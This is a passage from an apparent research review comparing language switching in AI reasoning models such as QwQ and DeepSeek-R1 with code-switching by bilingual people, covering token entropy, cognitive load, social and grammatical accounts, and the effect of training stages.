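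The tokens with the highest average entropy included *wait*, *however*, *thus*, *suppose* and *because*. Those with the lowest were mostly the ends of words and pieces of code or formulas. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy ones "forking tokens", because the reasoning can take different paths after each one.

They tested the idea by setting the temperature separately for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672. Lowering the temperature at the forking tokens harmed results more than lowering it at the other tokens. Raising it at the other tokens could turn the output into nonsense. Two other papers use similar ideas. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the tokens contributing most of the entropy are mainly transition words, and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats every position above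 an entropy threshold as a decision point.

Li and colleagues found that QwQ sometimes switched language at such words, including *wait*, *maybe* and *perhaps*. If these words also have high entropy in Chinese solutions, some of the switching coincides with forks. But QwQ most often switched for a short phrase such as *undefined*, and the lists of forking tokens give no evidence that such phrases usually have high entropy.

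Reinforcement learning also seems to leave most high-entropy positions where they were. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model with RLVR and compared the 20% of positions with the highest entropy before and after training. The two sets overlapped by 86.67%, compared with about 20% expected by chance. If the same is true of models that start mixing languages during RLVR, training probably doesn't create many new high-entropy positions where they could switch. It would have to change which language they use at the existing ones, or make them switch at low-entropy positions.

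### Forks that lead to the same place

High entropy can also come from a choice that makes no difference to the reasoning. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give the example of a model choosing between *company* and *company's*. Entropy was high because both were likely, but the argument would have continued the same way after either. They present this as a case study and don't count how often it happens.

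In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected phrases of three to five words that recur across many successful solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", and classified the tokens in them as planning tokens. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. They report that most of the others only varied the wording or details of a calculation.

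The 10% is probably too low an estimate of real decisions. The method recognises only common phrases, so it misses plans the model words unusually, and choosing one calculation over another can matter too. Still, many high-entropy tokens in the paper's example fall in ordinary passages where the model is only carrying out a step. Training a model to have higher entropy at every token also failed to improve its accuracy consistently in the paper's experiments.

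A choice between a word and its translation could easily be mistaken for a fork in the reasoning. If a bilingual model gave 三角形 and *triangle* a probability of one half each, the entropy would be 1 bit, or 0.693 with natural logarithms. Both figures are above the threshold of 0.672 that Wang, Yu and colleagues used to identify forking tokens, so their method would record a fork even though the two options differ only in language.

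Pang and colleagues developed a test that could tell these cases apart. They take the five highest-entropy positions in a response and try the three most likely alternatives to the token at each one. The model writes ten new continuations for each alternative. If more than half of them reach a different final answer from the original, they count the position as a fork.

To apply the test to QwQ, researchers would replace *undefined* with 无意义 and let the model finish the problem ten times. If the answer stayed the same, the switch was probably a matter of wording. If replacing *perhaps* with its Chinese equivalent often changed the answer, that switch would deserve more attention. In hard mathematics, ten continuations from the original token might also disagree with each other, so researchers would have to compare the two sets of continuations instead of checking them all against a single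 answer.

How long the uncertainty lasts may also help show why a model switches language. *ARES* (2025), a study of models that reason about images and text, notes that the entropy of a single token often reflects a choice of punctuation or function word. Averaging entropy over several consecutive tokens was better at finding the tokens that mattered for the reasoning. Entropy should be high for a single token if QwQ is only choosing between *undefined* and its Chinese synonyms, but already high over several tokens before the switch if it changes to English because it is stuck.

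### The same test for people and models

Comparisons between people and models currently use different measurements on each side:

| | Chinese-English forum posts | Command R |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the probabilities | An outside language model | The model that wrote the text |
| Languages included | One at a time | All at once |
| Compared with | A similar position in another sentence | Every other token |

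Entropy in the forum posts was measured with a separate Chinese model that had no English words among its possible outputs, so the availability of an English translation couldn't raise it. In the Command R study, an available translation could raise the model's entropy. This difference in measurement may explain why the studies found an entropy effect in a model but not in people.

Surprisal is even harder to compare if we use a model's own probabilities, because greedy decoding seldom picks a token with high surprisal. Bhattacharya used outside models to show that the English words in the forum posts were less predictable than their Chinese equivalents. QwQ could show the same pattern under an outside model, even though its own probabilities seem to show the opposite.

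A matched test would apply the method used on the forum posts to QwQ's traces. Bilingual people would translate each switched word, and any earlier English in the trace, into Chinese, leaving only Chinese and formulas. For each switch, the researchers would find a sentence from another trace that stayed in Chinese and had a similar grammatical structure at the same position. They would then use an outside Chinese model to calculate surprisal and entropy at both positions, and run a regression to test whether either predicted the switch after controlling for word length and frequency.

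An outside model trained on Chinese mathematics textbooks, with the English removed, would be more suitable than one trained on Wikipedia, like the 5-gram models for the forum posts. A Wikipedia model would assign low probability to most mathematical terms, whether or not QwQ switched at them. The outside model would also have to compute the probability of whole words, since a switched word may correspond to several Chinese tokens.

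Researchers could then reverse the comparison and measure the forum posts with a bilingual model's probabilities. They would give the model each post up to the word before *basement* and record the token entropy, the language entropy and the entropy among Chinese tokens, then do the same for the matched sentence. This would put human and model switches on the same scale, though it wouldn't reveal the student's own uncertainty.

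If the Chinese words at QwQ's switch points were less predictable to the outside model than those in the matched sentences, QwQ would resemble the students in a way that the availability of English couldn't explain, although it might still switch for a different reason. If only QwQ's own token entropy were higher, and the increase disappeared when we looked at Chinese tokens alone, the most likely explanation would be that QwQ had an English translation available.

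No published study appears to report the token entropy at switch points in the traces of a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason. Li and colleagues come closest. They calculated language entropy in QwQ's traces but give no values for its natural switches. Wang, Yu and colleagues measured token entropy throughout a reasoning model's traces but did not look at language switches. QwQ's weights are public, so researchers could recover the token probabilities by running its existing traces through the model again.

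## Mental load and problem difficulty

*Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load* uses the example of two bilingual friends to explain how mental load may affect language control. The friends can give a conversation their full attention on a quiet park bench, but in a busy airport they also have to listen for flight announcements. They may therefore control their languages less well in the airport, even if they need the same words in both places.

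Cognitive load is the demand one task places on mental resources that another task needs at the same time. It differs from the difficulty of a problem and from the length of an answer. A riddle can be hard but have a one-word answer, and copying a long list of phone numbers takes little thought. Psychologists vary load by giving people a second task and leaving the first unchanged. Researchers who study models give them harder problems instead, which usually also changes the length and vocabulary of the answers.

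### Why load might let the other language through

In Green's model of bilingual control, suppressing a language uses general mental resources. If another task uses some of those resources, words from the suppressed language are more likely to slip out. A speaker's stronger language needs the most suppression, so its words should be the most likely to slip out under load. Calvillo and colleagues cite psychologist Stanislav Dornic's 1978 work on stress and language dominance for the view that load weakens inhibition and makes switching more likely.

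Using a weaker language also seems to take more effort in itself. In *A dual task study of cognitive effort in bilingual language processing* (2026), three groups of Spanish speakers kept a Spanish phrase in mind while doing a task that didn't involve language. People raised in Spanish did that task most accurately, and people who had learned Spanish late did it least accurately. Switching to a stronger language could therefore free some mental capacity, although the experiment doesn't show that anyone switches for this reason.

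*Codeswitching* (2020), an article on how bilinguals plan speech, suggests that people practised at mixing languages switch to get around difficulties in planning what to say. Mental load would still lead to switching, but as a remedy rather than a slip. Switches of this kind should be most common among practised switchers and should make speaking easier. Slips should also happen to people who are trying to keep to one language, and we would expect those people to correct themselves.

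### Language learners who get stuck

Li and colleagues say that switching reduces people's cognitive load, and cite Lehti-Eklund's (2012) *Code-switching to first language in repair*, a study of a Swedish lesson at a Finnish secondary school. She analysed video of students who had been learning Swedish for five years, focusing on repair, the moments when speakers sort out a misunderstanding or another problem in the conversation. The students tended to use Swedish for the work of the lesson and their first language for dealing with each other. According to Walter (2019), in *Student Uses of the First Language for L2 Classroom Interactions*, they also did most of the repair in their first language.

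Observing one lesson can't show that mental load caused these switches. The students may have treated Swedish as the language for exercises, and switched out of it to sort out a misunderstanding with a classmate because that wasn't part of an exercise.

In his own study, Walter recorded two pairs of American students in a second-semester German course as they compared regions of Germany and the United States. About a fifth of their turns contained some English. One student said *in den USA uh gibt es let's see* ("in the US, uh, there are, let's see"), and Walter attributes placeholders like *let's see* to the load of processing a second language. He counted 43 placeholders and exclamations, but the total includes *um* and *oh*, which few people would call a change of language. The students also used English for reasons other than load, such as to name regions (*New England*, *Midwest*) and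 to translate German words for each other.

QwQ's *wait a minute* and *maybe* are much like *let's see*, since all three fill time while the speaker or model works out what comes next. But the students were near-beginners in German, whereas QwQ solved about nine in ten of its mathematics problems in Chinese, so the strain of using the language is much less likely to explain its switches.

### Long sentences

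Keeping track of how a sentence began can itself load a speaker's memory. In 2011 the linguist Eva Duran Eppler proposed that people switch languages more often when a word is far from the word it depends on grammatically. In "read the book", *book* comes two words after *read*. In "read the long, badly translated book", it comes five words after, and by then a speaker may have forgotten which language *read* was in.

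Calvillo and colleagues tested grammatical distance as a predictor of switching in the Chinese students' forum posts, but it was not in the best set of predictors they selected. This is weak evidence against Eppler, because Calvillo and colleagues had matched each switched sentence with one of similar grammar, which left little difference in distance to detect.

The length of the whole sentence predicted switching better than any other measure in the study. Sentences two standard deviations longer had about 1.8 times the odds of a switch (e^0.58), compared with 1.45 times for surprisal. The study attributes both effects to the effort of production.

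But longer sentences also have more words that could be in English. If each word had an independent 5% chance of being English, 23% of five-word sentences and 64% of twenty-word sentences would contain at least one English word, even if the writers were under the same load. Calvillo and colleagues compared sentences with and without a switch, so their result includes this effect. Switches per word would be a better measure, but still an uncertain guide to load in forum posts, because people writing them can stop and think for as long as they like.

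### Adding a second task

Experiments that vary load directly give mixed results. In *Differential adaptation*, 78 Chinese-English bilinguals named pictures, sometimes while also listening for a particular tone. When they could choose the language, load made them more selective about English. They used it if the word came quickly and otherwise used Chinese, their first language. This fits the idea that load favours the stronger language. But when a cue told them which language to use, load led them to suppress Chinese more strongly overall, which protected their English. If load simply reduced the capacity for suppression, they should have suppressed Chinese less.

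The same paper describes an earlier experiment that is a closer test of switching in mid-sentence. Participants recalled pictures while sorting items by meaning, and they switched within sentences significantly less when the load was high. One explanation is that such a switch has to fit the grammar of both languages, and finding a suitable place takes effort. Another is that people under load fall back on whichever way of speaking needs the least control.

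Using a language chosen by someone else appears to be more demanding than choosing one freely. In *Dual-tasking while using two languages*, participants named pictures while responding to tones. They were faster at both tasks when they could choose the language than when they had to follow a cue.

Blanco-Elorrieta and Pylkkänen's experiment, in which free switches produced no extra activity in the brain's control regions, points the same way. Their 19 Arabic-English bilinguals named pictures in 1,094 milliseconds on average when they could use either language, against 1,159 when a colour dictated it, and free switches caused no reliable delay. (With so few participants, a small delay would be easy to miss, and larger experiments did find one.)

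*Bilingual Language Switching in the Laboratory versus in the Wild* also tests natural speech, but only in listeners. Participants heard five one-minute clips from a real conversation, with 70 switches in all. The switches produced extra activity in auditory areas but not in the control regions. The results therefore show that natural switches are easy to follow, but not how much control the two speakers needed.

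If people who mix languages freely aren't suppressing either one, mental load can't make them switch by weakening suppression, and a switch in their speech isn't a sign of strain. The suppression account works best for someone who is trying to stay in one language, such as a student in a Swedish lesson. A model trained only on whether its final answer is correct has no comparable reason to stay in Chinese.

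### Logic puzzles with two to eight characters

Wang, Lange and colleagues gave twelve models puzzles about knights, whose statements are all true, and knaves, whose statements are all false. The solver has to work out which characters are which. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A puzzle with n characters has 2ⁿ possible combinations of knights and knaves, so there are 4 for two characters and 256 for eight.

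The puzzles came in six languages, and language mixing generally increased with the number of characters in the puzzle. This is the best-controlled evidence that difficulty matters, because an eight-character puzzle requires hardly any more vocabulary than a two-character one. But solving it requires working through more cases, so the traces are probably longer, and Wang and colleagues report no control for length.

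However, difficulty alone isn't enough to cause switching. With English prompts, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B fell from 92% on two-character puzzles to 63% on eight-character ones, yet its mixing entropy for English was only 0.01. The human account could explain this if English is the model's strongest language, since there would be no stronger language to hold back.

Mental load explains the results for the full DeepSeek-R1 less well. The model scored 0.48 with French prompts but only 0.06 with Arabic and 0.01 with Japanese. It solved between 86% and 92% of the four-character puzzles in each of these languages, so they don't seem to have been harder for it in French.

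Wang and colleagues calculated each entropy from the average share of each language across a group of traces. If a model answered half the Arabic puzzles entirely in Arabic and the other half entirely in English, the group would score 1 bit, although no trace changed language. Some of the increase with difficulty could therefore come from models that worked in English from the first line when a puzzle was hard.

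Wang and colleagues found the same trend in multiple-choice questions on school and college subjects. The values for the 70B model are:

| Subject | Elementary | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Physics | not tested | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Chemistry | not tested | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Computer science | not tested | 0.15 | 0.20 |

These levels differ in much more than difficulty. The biggest increase is between elementary and high-school mathematics. High-school problems probably contain far more algebraic notation, and lines of symbols can confuse the language detector. College questions also use more technical terms. High-school mathematics scores higher than college chemistry or computer science, so course level can't be the main influence on these numbers.

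### When a model loses the requested language

Shafique and Marchisio told models which language to reason in, which is closer to the situation where the human account applies. Their mathematics problems had four levels of difficulty, from school exercises to the hardest olympiad and research-level problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept to Russian in 97.1% of its traces at the lowest level and 86.7% at the highest. For Telugu, the share fell from 99.2% at the lowest level to 11.7% at the second.

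Harder problems again led to little switching away from English. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, used English in nearly all its traces even as its accuracy fell from 94% to 14%.

We might expect a gradual decline, as in Russian, if harder problems left less capacity for following the instruction. The collapse in Telugu looks more like a change of working language for a different kind of problem, since the second level introduces university mathematics. However, four levels are too few to tell a sudden break from a steep decline.

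The results for Bengali show why difficulty is hard to define for a model that changes language. From the first difficulty level to the second, the share of traces in Bengali fell from 97.9% to 1.6%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 47.5% to 50.9%. By accuracy, the second level was no harder than the first, but it might have been much harder if the model had stayed in Bengali.

### More switches in longer traces

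Li and colleagues divided the number of switches by the number of tokens, so a long trace doesn't score higher because it has more places to switch. QwQ's rate still rose slightly in longer traces, as did the share of text not in the prompt's language. Harder problems also produced longer traces. Li and colleagues conclude that the model uses more language mixing as a strategy for difficult problems.

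Their analysis doesn't test that directly. It compares difficulty with length, and length with switching, but not difficulty with switching at a given length. A long trace doesn't always mean a hard problem, because the model may have checked an easy answer five times.

The rate could also rise because English already in the trace makes further switches more likely. Suppose a model switches twice in its first 1,000 tokens and four times in each 1,000 after that. A 1,000-token trace would average 2 switches per 1,000 tokens and a 4,000-token trace 3.5, even if the problem never became harder. Comparing only the first 500 tokens of easy and hard solutions would remove most of this effect.

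None of these comparisons isolates difficulty:

| Comparison | Vocabulary | Symbols | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, logic puzzles | Nearly constant | Probably few | Not controlled |
| Wang and colleagues, school and college subjects | Changes with level | Not removed | Not controlled |
| Li and colleagues, mathematics problems | Not controlled | Removed | Switches counted per token |

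The most useful next step would be to combine the two methods by counting QwQ's switches per token in the logic puzzles, then comparing traces of similar length.

### Changing language after an apparent error

Li and colleagues suggest that a complete change of language may help a stuck model "clear its mind", which is close to the idea of relieving load. In one trace, QwQ wrote in Chinese that it might need to simplify further, added 或者 ("or"), and continued in English with "maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product". They add that the other language might also supply cues, that such changes happen mostly on harder problems, and that the model often still fails.

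The failures are weak evidence about whether changing language was a mistake. QwQ gets stuck on problems it was already likely to get wrong, so we should expect a low success rate whether or not changing language does harm. Similarly, Lin and Jurgens found that models did worse on reasoning tasks when their switches came in bursts, but the bursts needn't be the cause. A model may change language repeatedly because it is already failing.

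To find out, researchers would have to compare how the traces continue from the point of the switch with and without English. Li and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for switches in general, but they don't report separate results for switches at an impasse.

The examples also suggest a simpler explanation than a fresh start. In both of the complete switches that Li and colleagues print, QwQ had already expressed doubt in Chinese, and English began immediately after 或者, with *perhaps* in one case and *maybe* in the other. Both words are common in English reasoning, and QwQ also used *maybe* to start sentences that continued in Chinese. A complete switch may therefore begin as an ordinary inserted word and continue because each English word makes another more likely. Difficulty would still matter, since a model that is stuck has more reason to write *maybe*, but the model wouldn't need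 to be short of capacity.

In Walter's study, by contrast, the students Jack and Tom switched to English at such moments to work out what a question meant, then went back to German to answer it. The published excerpts from QwQ break off soon after the switch, so they don't show how often the model returned to Chinese after working out how to proceed.

### Whether a model can be under load

A standard language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, whether the token completes a common phrase or settles a proof. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is about 64 billion operations. Attending to the earlier text adds more, and this amount grows as the trace gets longer. Such a model can spend more computation on a hard problem only by writing more tokens. A person can think harder without saying anything, so length and effort are easier to separate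 in people than in models.

For load to work in a model as it does in people, solving the problem would also have to use up something the model needs to keep to one language. A standard model has no known store of effort that both tasks draw on. The tasks could still interfere with each other, because the same fixed-size vectors have to carry information about both the mathematics and the language of the text. That would be a different kind of capacity limit, and nobody has shown that it causes switching.

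Wang and colleagues found a match between the scripts in a model's hidden layers and those in its traces. As the Hindi puzzles gained characters, Latin script became more common in both the 70B model's layers and its traces, and Hindi script became less common. Across the levels of difficulty, the correlation for Latin script was 0.89. A stronger language taking over under load could explain this, but the layers may also just reflect traces that had already moved into English, since a model in the middle of an English passage will naturally have English in its hidden layers. It would be more informative to compare only points where the trace was still entirely in Hindi.

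Researchers could also use the psychologists' method and give QwQ a second task. It could solve the same Chinese problems while keeping count of how often it had used a certain Chinese word. A control version would include an equally long instruction that gave it nothing extra to do. If the second task increased switching at the same points in the solutions, with no more English in the preceding text, that would be evidence that the two tasks compete. If only harder problems increased switching, the cause would more likely be what the model writes when a problem is hard.

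## Social purpose, quotation and grammar

People also switch language when they have no trouble finding a word. The American linguist John Gumperz gave the example of a father in India whose son was learning to swim. The father told the boy in Hindi to go to the side, then called out in English, "Keep to the side!" The boy had already heard the instruction in a language he understood, so the English added urgency but no new information.

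### Switching for another person's sake

In 1982 Gumperz listed several such uses. Bilinguals may switch languages to quote someone, to show which of several people they are addressing, to interject, to repeat something for emphasis or clarity, or to comment on what they have just said. The direction of the switch can also matter. When a Puerto Rican mother called her children first in Spanish and then in English, the bilinguals Gumperz consulted took it as a warning, while the reverse order sounded to them more like a personal appeal. His explanation was that minorities often associate their own language with family and friends, and the majority language with outsiders and authority.

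Carol Myers-Scotton, who worked mainly in East Africa, explained switching by what people expect in a given setting. A speaker who uses an unexpected language is trying to change the relationship. In one of her examples, a farmer in western Kenya hints to a salaried worker that he needs money. The worker answers in English, "You have got a land", then repeats this in Swahili and in the local language they share. English was associated with education and a salary, so starting in English put some distance between the two men. Among people who mix languages all the time, however, everyone expects it. Mixing may express that they belong to both groups, and individual switches don't need separate reasons.

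The German linguist Peter Auer thought that the meaning of a switch depends on where it comes in the conversation, so lists of functions were not enough. He wanted analysts to check their interpretations against what the other person does next. If someone switches to Spanish and her friend answers in Spanish, they may be settling on a language for the conversation, but if the friend carries on in English, the Spanish may only have marked an aside.

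### A trace without a listener

Auer's check can't work on a reasoning trace, because nobody replies while the model is writing it. Some of the uses that Gumperz and Myers-Scotton described do have parallels in traces, though:

| Use in conversation | Closest parallel in a reasoning trace |
|---|---|
| Quoting someone | A model that reasons in English quotes a Japanese question in Japanese |
| Repeating for emphasis or clarity | QwQ writes 最终答案, then the heading "Final Answer" |
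| Interjecting | QwQ begins a Chinese sentence with *maybe* |
| Commenting on what came before | QwQ suggests a further step in Chinese, then adds in English that it may have made a mistake |
| Showing whom one is addressing | None |
| Changing a relationship | None |

The switches are similar in form but don't necessarily serve the same purpose. The father at the pool repeated himself because the boy might not listen, whereas "Final Answer" is a stock heading that probably appeared in thousands of worked solutions in QwQ's training data. Li and colleagues list expressivity, precision, reduced cognitive load and efficiency as needs that people and models may share. Only expressivity comes close to a social purpose.

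One reply is that models learn mostly from text that people wrote for readers. A model could have learned to switch languages for emphasis and kept doing so where no reader is present, much as people gesture on the phone.

This is plausible for some switches. Chinese writers put English words into Chinese sentences, so a model can learn the pattern from them. It is much less plausible for a Chinese passage in the answer to a Thai question, since few people write that way. The reply could also explain almost any switch as an echo of something a person once wrote, so it needs to make a prediction that could fail.

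Bilinguals usually switch less when they talk to someone who knows only one of their languages. If QwQ has learned to adapt to readers, its traces should contain less English when the prompt describes a reader who probably knows only Chinese. Researchers could give it the same Chinese problem twice, once from a primary-school pupil in rural Gansu and once from a Chinese engineer in California. The prompts shouldn't mention languages, because the model might take that as an instruction to stay in Chinese.

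A model talking with a person can be prompted to switch languages in ways the person likes. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (Geckt, Fricke and Wintner, 2025) describes a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English while working with people on a Map Task, in which one partner guides the other along a route. Participants generally enjoyed the mixing as long as it was predictable. The researchers prompted the bot to follow particular switching strategies, so the experiments tested how people respond to a model's switches, not whether a model would adapt its switching to a partner unprompted.

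### Quoting the question

Among the conversational uses of switching, quotation has the clearest counterpart in models. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) studied the s1 family of models. Its developers had further trained the multilingual model Qwen2.5-Instruct on 1,000 English reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-Instruct had answered school mathematics problems in the language of the question, but s1 reasoned and answered mainly in English.

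Yong and colleagues examined s1's reasoning about questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese. At least 92.5% of the sentences were entirely in English. When s1 mixed languages, it mostly quoted a phrase in the original language and then discussed it in English, a pattern the researchers call "quote-and-think".

One Japanese question was about a robe that takes two rolls of blue fibre and half that amount of white. The model quoted 白色の繊維をその半分用いる, translated it roughly as "white fibers the half amount", and concluded that その ("that") refers to the blue fibre. It then made up a different phrase, 白色の繊維を2巻分とその半分 ("two rolls of white fibre and half of that"), and noted that it would mean something else. Yong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works with the Japanese wording itself and doesn't merely translate the question into English. The made-up phrase supports their interpretation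 because the model can't have copied it whole from the question.

An English-speaking lawyer discussing a French contract might do much the same, keeping the French where the exact wording matters. But the training data suggest a simpler origin for the model's habit. In 68.3% of s1's 1,000 training examples, the trace quoted phrases and then discussed them, and in at least half of those it copied phrases directly from the question. Both question and trace were in English, so the copying never caused a change of language. When the question is in Japanese, the same habit puts Japanese into an English text, without any separate reason to switch.

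Copying also accounts for most of the mixed sentences without quotation marks. Annotators examined these sentences in the traces of the largest s1 model and found that the foreign words came from the question in at least 70% of them. Copying explains the Russian traces less well, because s1 switched to Russian for a whole sentence and then back to English more often than it did with the other languages.

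A bilingual telling a story may quote someone in a language that person didn't use, because the contrast shows where the quotation begins. There is one faintly similar case in s1. In a trace that the researchers had steered into Japanese, the model wrote about how the question would read in English and quoted "how many rolls are needed in total?", which wasn't in the prompt. The English was a possible wording of the question, though, rather than a way to set off someone's words.

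Quotation can't explain most of QwQ's switches, because quoting a Chinese question while reasoning in Chinese doesn't change the language. The word *undefined* in the polar-coordinates solution, for example, must have another cause.

### Where grammar allows a switch

Bilinguals' switches within a sentence follow a pattern. In 1980 the linguist Shana Poplack analysed 1,835 switches by 20 Puerto Rican speakers in New York and found hardly any that broke the grammar of either language. She proposed the equivalence constraint, which holds that people switch only where the word order of the two languages matches. English puts the adjective before the noun in *white house*, while Spanish puts it after the noun in *casa blanca*, so speakers shouldn't switch between the two words and say *white casa* or *casa white*.

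In Myers-Scotton's matrix language frame, one language, called the matrix language, supplies the word order and the grammatical words and endings, while the other can supply content words, such as *meeting* in 我明天有个 meeting.

The two proposals differ on phrases such as 通过A的 line ("the line through A"). Chinese puts "through A" before the noun, and English puts it after. The matrix language frame allows the phrase because the English noun is in the correct place for Chinese. The equivalence constraint rules it out because the two languages' word orders don't match at the switch point.

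Both proposals have counterexamples, and linguists dispute what these show. In 1986 Susan Berk-Seligson reported that Spanish-Hebrew bilinguals in Jerusalem broke the equivalence constraint. Poplack and her colleagues treat many apparent violations elsewhere as borrowings, because they don't count a single foreign word that follows the surrounding grammar as a switch. *Line* could be explained the same way, but critics object that this makes the constraint hard to refute. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe sometimes say *ma-days*, with both the Shona plural prefix *ma-* and the English *-s*. Under Myers-Scotton's theory, the English ending shouldn't be there if Shona provides the frame, and she later refined the theory to allow some endings of this kind.

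No published study appears to have tested either proposal on reasoning traces. The examples Li and colleagues quote from QwQ are mostly compatible with both. In "the ratio of 相似 triangles", the adjective 相似 ("similar") comes before the noun, as in both languages. In "maybe 我需要找到一个多项式" ("maybe I need to find a polynomial"), the adverb comes first, which both languages allow.

A model could follow these rules without any special grammar for mixed sentences. Where the word orders match, the same kind of word is likely to come next in Chinese and in English, so words from both languages are likely candidates. Geometry offers a better test, since it is full of phrases like "the line through A". Researchers could compare how often QwQ switches to an English noun after a long Chinese description and after a simple adjective. If the equivalence constraint applied to the model, it would rarely switch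 after the long descriptions.

### Two comparisons with human switching

Lin and Jurgens made the first broad comparison between models' switches and people's in their workshop paper *Let's Think 一步一步* ("step by step", 2025). They collected 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages and sorted the switches by function (what a switch is for), form (which language is used for which job) and coherence (how natural and accurate the result is). They conclude that human and model switching "partially align". Their later corpus has 14,000 traces from 17 models in 23 languages.

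In the later version, Lin and Jurgens list four functions for switching language. A model may translate a foreign phrase to understand it, use a second language to clarify an ambiguous word, add a translation in parentheses, or keep a word from the prompt. All four concern the meaning of a text rather than identity or a relationship with the reader.

That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lin and Jurgens built the list from descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had asked it how each trace used code-switching in its reasoning, and that wording makes answers about problem-solving more likely. The people who checked Gemini's descriptions were better placed to spot a function it had invented than one it had missed.

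Models resemble bilingual people most clearly when they quote and when they switch to a stronger language. They differ from people in which stronger language they choose, since prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mostly in Chinese. In one example from the workshop poster, the prompt asks in Arabic whether a young woman should take a job in another city. The model reasons in Chinese, puts some Arabic words in quotation marks, and answers in English. The English answer follows the format given in the prompt, which was an English sentence, but nothing in the part of the prompt shown on the poster calls for Chinese.

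Nine of the 17 models in the later corpus officially support only English and Chinese. Those models are probably much stronger in Chinese than in Arabic, so switching to Chinese may still compensate for a weakness, as it can in people. But a person who knew both languages would also consider the reader, and would be unlikely to explain a decision in Chinese to an Arabic speaker.

The scripts in a model's traces match those in its hidden layers, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign of "latent processing preferences". Such a preference could lead a model to use Chinese regardless of who will read the result. It doesn't explain why these models sometimes prefer Chinese to English, which they also support.

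### Natural switches and correct answers

If models benefited from switching as people do, we might expect more natural switching to go with better reasoning. The workshop paper reported that traces with more fluent switching were more likely to reach correct answers, particularly in languages with little training data.

In the later work, Lin and Jurgens did not find this link between fluency and correct answers in the 7,000 traces they analysed from the larger corpus. The relationship was slightly negative in a further set of 80,532 traces from three models and versions of them with extra training. Semantic accuracy, meaning whether the switched words are the right ones for the context, was positively associated with correct answers in both analyses.

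The original result may have been due to chance. The fluency effect passed the 5% significance threshold, but a study that tests eight unrelated measures has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of finding at least one such effect even if none is real. The larger corpus also covers more models and languages, so a link that held in the first sample may not hold in general.

However, poor measurement could have hidden a real link. A Qwen model rated fluency on a scale from 1 to 3. When Lin and Jurgens tested this rater on 5,000 mixed-language texts that already had fluency scores, the rank correlation was only 0.445, where 1 would mean that both sets of scores ranked the texts in the same order. The average rating was 2.66, which leaves little room to distinguish good switching from excellent. The workshop poster also gives a reason for caution about automatic ratings, because it shows a score of five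 out of five for the Chinese answer about the job offer, even though the answer's last clause, 但家庭经济依赖 ("but the family economically depends"), leaves out whom the family depends on.

The link with semantic accuracy may not come from the switching itself. A model that misunderstands a Swahili question may both use the wrong English terms and get the answer wrong, even if the switching does no harm. The rater also read the reasoning as a whole, so may have given better marks to switched words in a convincing solution. The statistical analysis controlled for the model, the language and the question, but not for whether a model had understood a particular question in a particular language.

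Lin and Jurgens also measured how evenly the languages were mixed and how often they alternated. For k languages with shares pᵢ of the words, the Multilingual Index is

M = (1 − Σ pᵢ²) / [(k − 1) Σ pᵢ²],

which is 0 for one language and 1 for an even mix. The Integration Index is the share of transitions from one word to the next that change language. In the set of 80,532 traces, correct answers were more common when English was the main language and M was high, but less common when switches were frequent. English can be the main language in a fairly even mix. A trace that is 90% English and 10% Swahili has an M of 0.22, and one that is 60% English and 40% Swahili has an M of 0.92. If the second trace has all its Swahili in one block, its Integration Index is still close to zero.

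A trace that is good by these measures would therefore look more like a change of working language than a conversation among bilingual friends, who may switch several times in a sentence. For example, it could restate the question in Swahili and then solve it in English.

Lin and Jurgens came closest to testing the purpose of switches when they trained models on examples of mixed reasoning. In one version, a stronger model wrote the examples and chose where to switch. In the other, the researchers took reasoning in two languages and put a random half of the steps in English. If well-placed switches helped, the stronger model's examples should have raised accuracy more than the random ones. Accuracy rose by 0.16 percentage points with the stronger model's examples and by 0.25 with the random ones, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

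None of the six kinds of training that Lin and Jurgens tried, including training on reasoning entirely in the language of the question, changed overall accuracy by more than about a third of a percentage point. This doesn't support the idea that the placement of switches matters, but it can't rule it out, because the training may have been too light to reveal a difference.

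## How models come to switch, and whether switching helps them

All of a model's habits come from its training. Developers often release models from several stages of training, so researchers can look for the stage where switching appears.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of web pages and books. Few of these mix languages, but Li and colleagues think enough do for a model to pick up some switching. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Both favour text in one language, because it is easier to read. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

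Li and colleagues gave the Chinese version of MATH500 to models from each stage:

| Model | Latest kind of training | Answers with a switch | Switches per answer | Tokens between switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 668 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.8% | 0.36 | 1,987 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 217 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 32.2% | 9.95 | 191 |
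| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and RLHF | 8.4% | 0.39 | 3,575 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 7,049 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a reward for keeping to one language | 27.1% | 4.39 | 688 |

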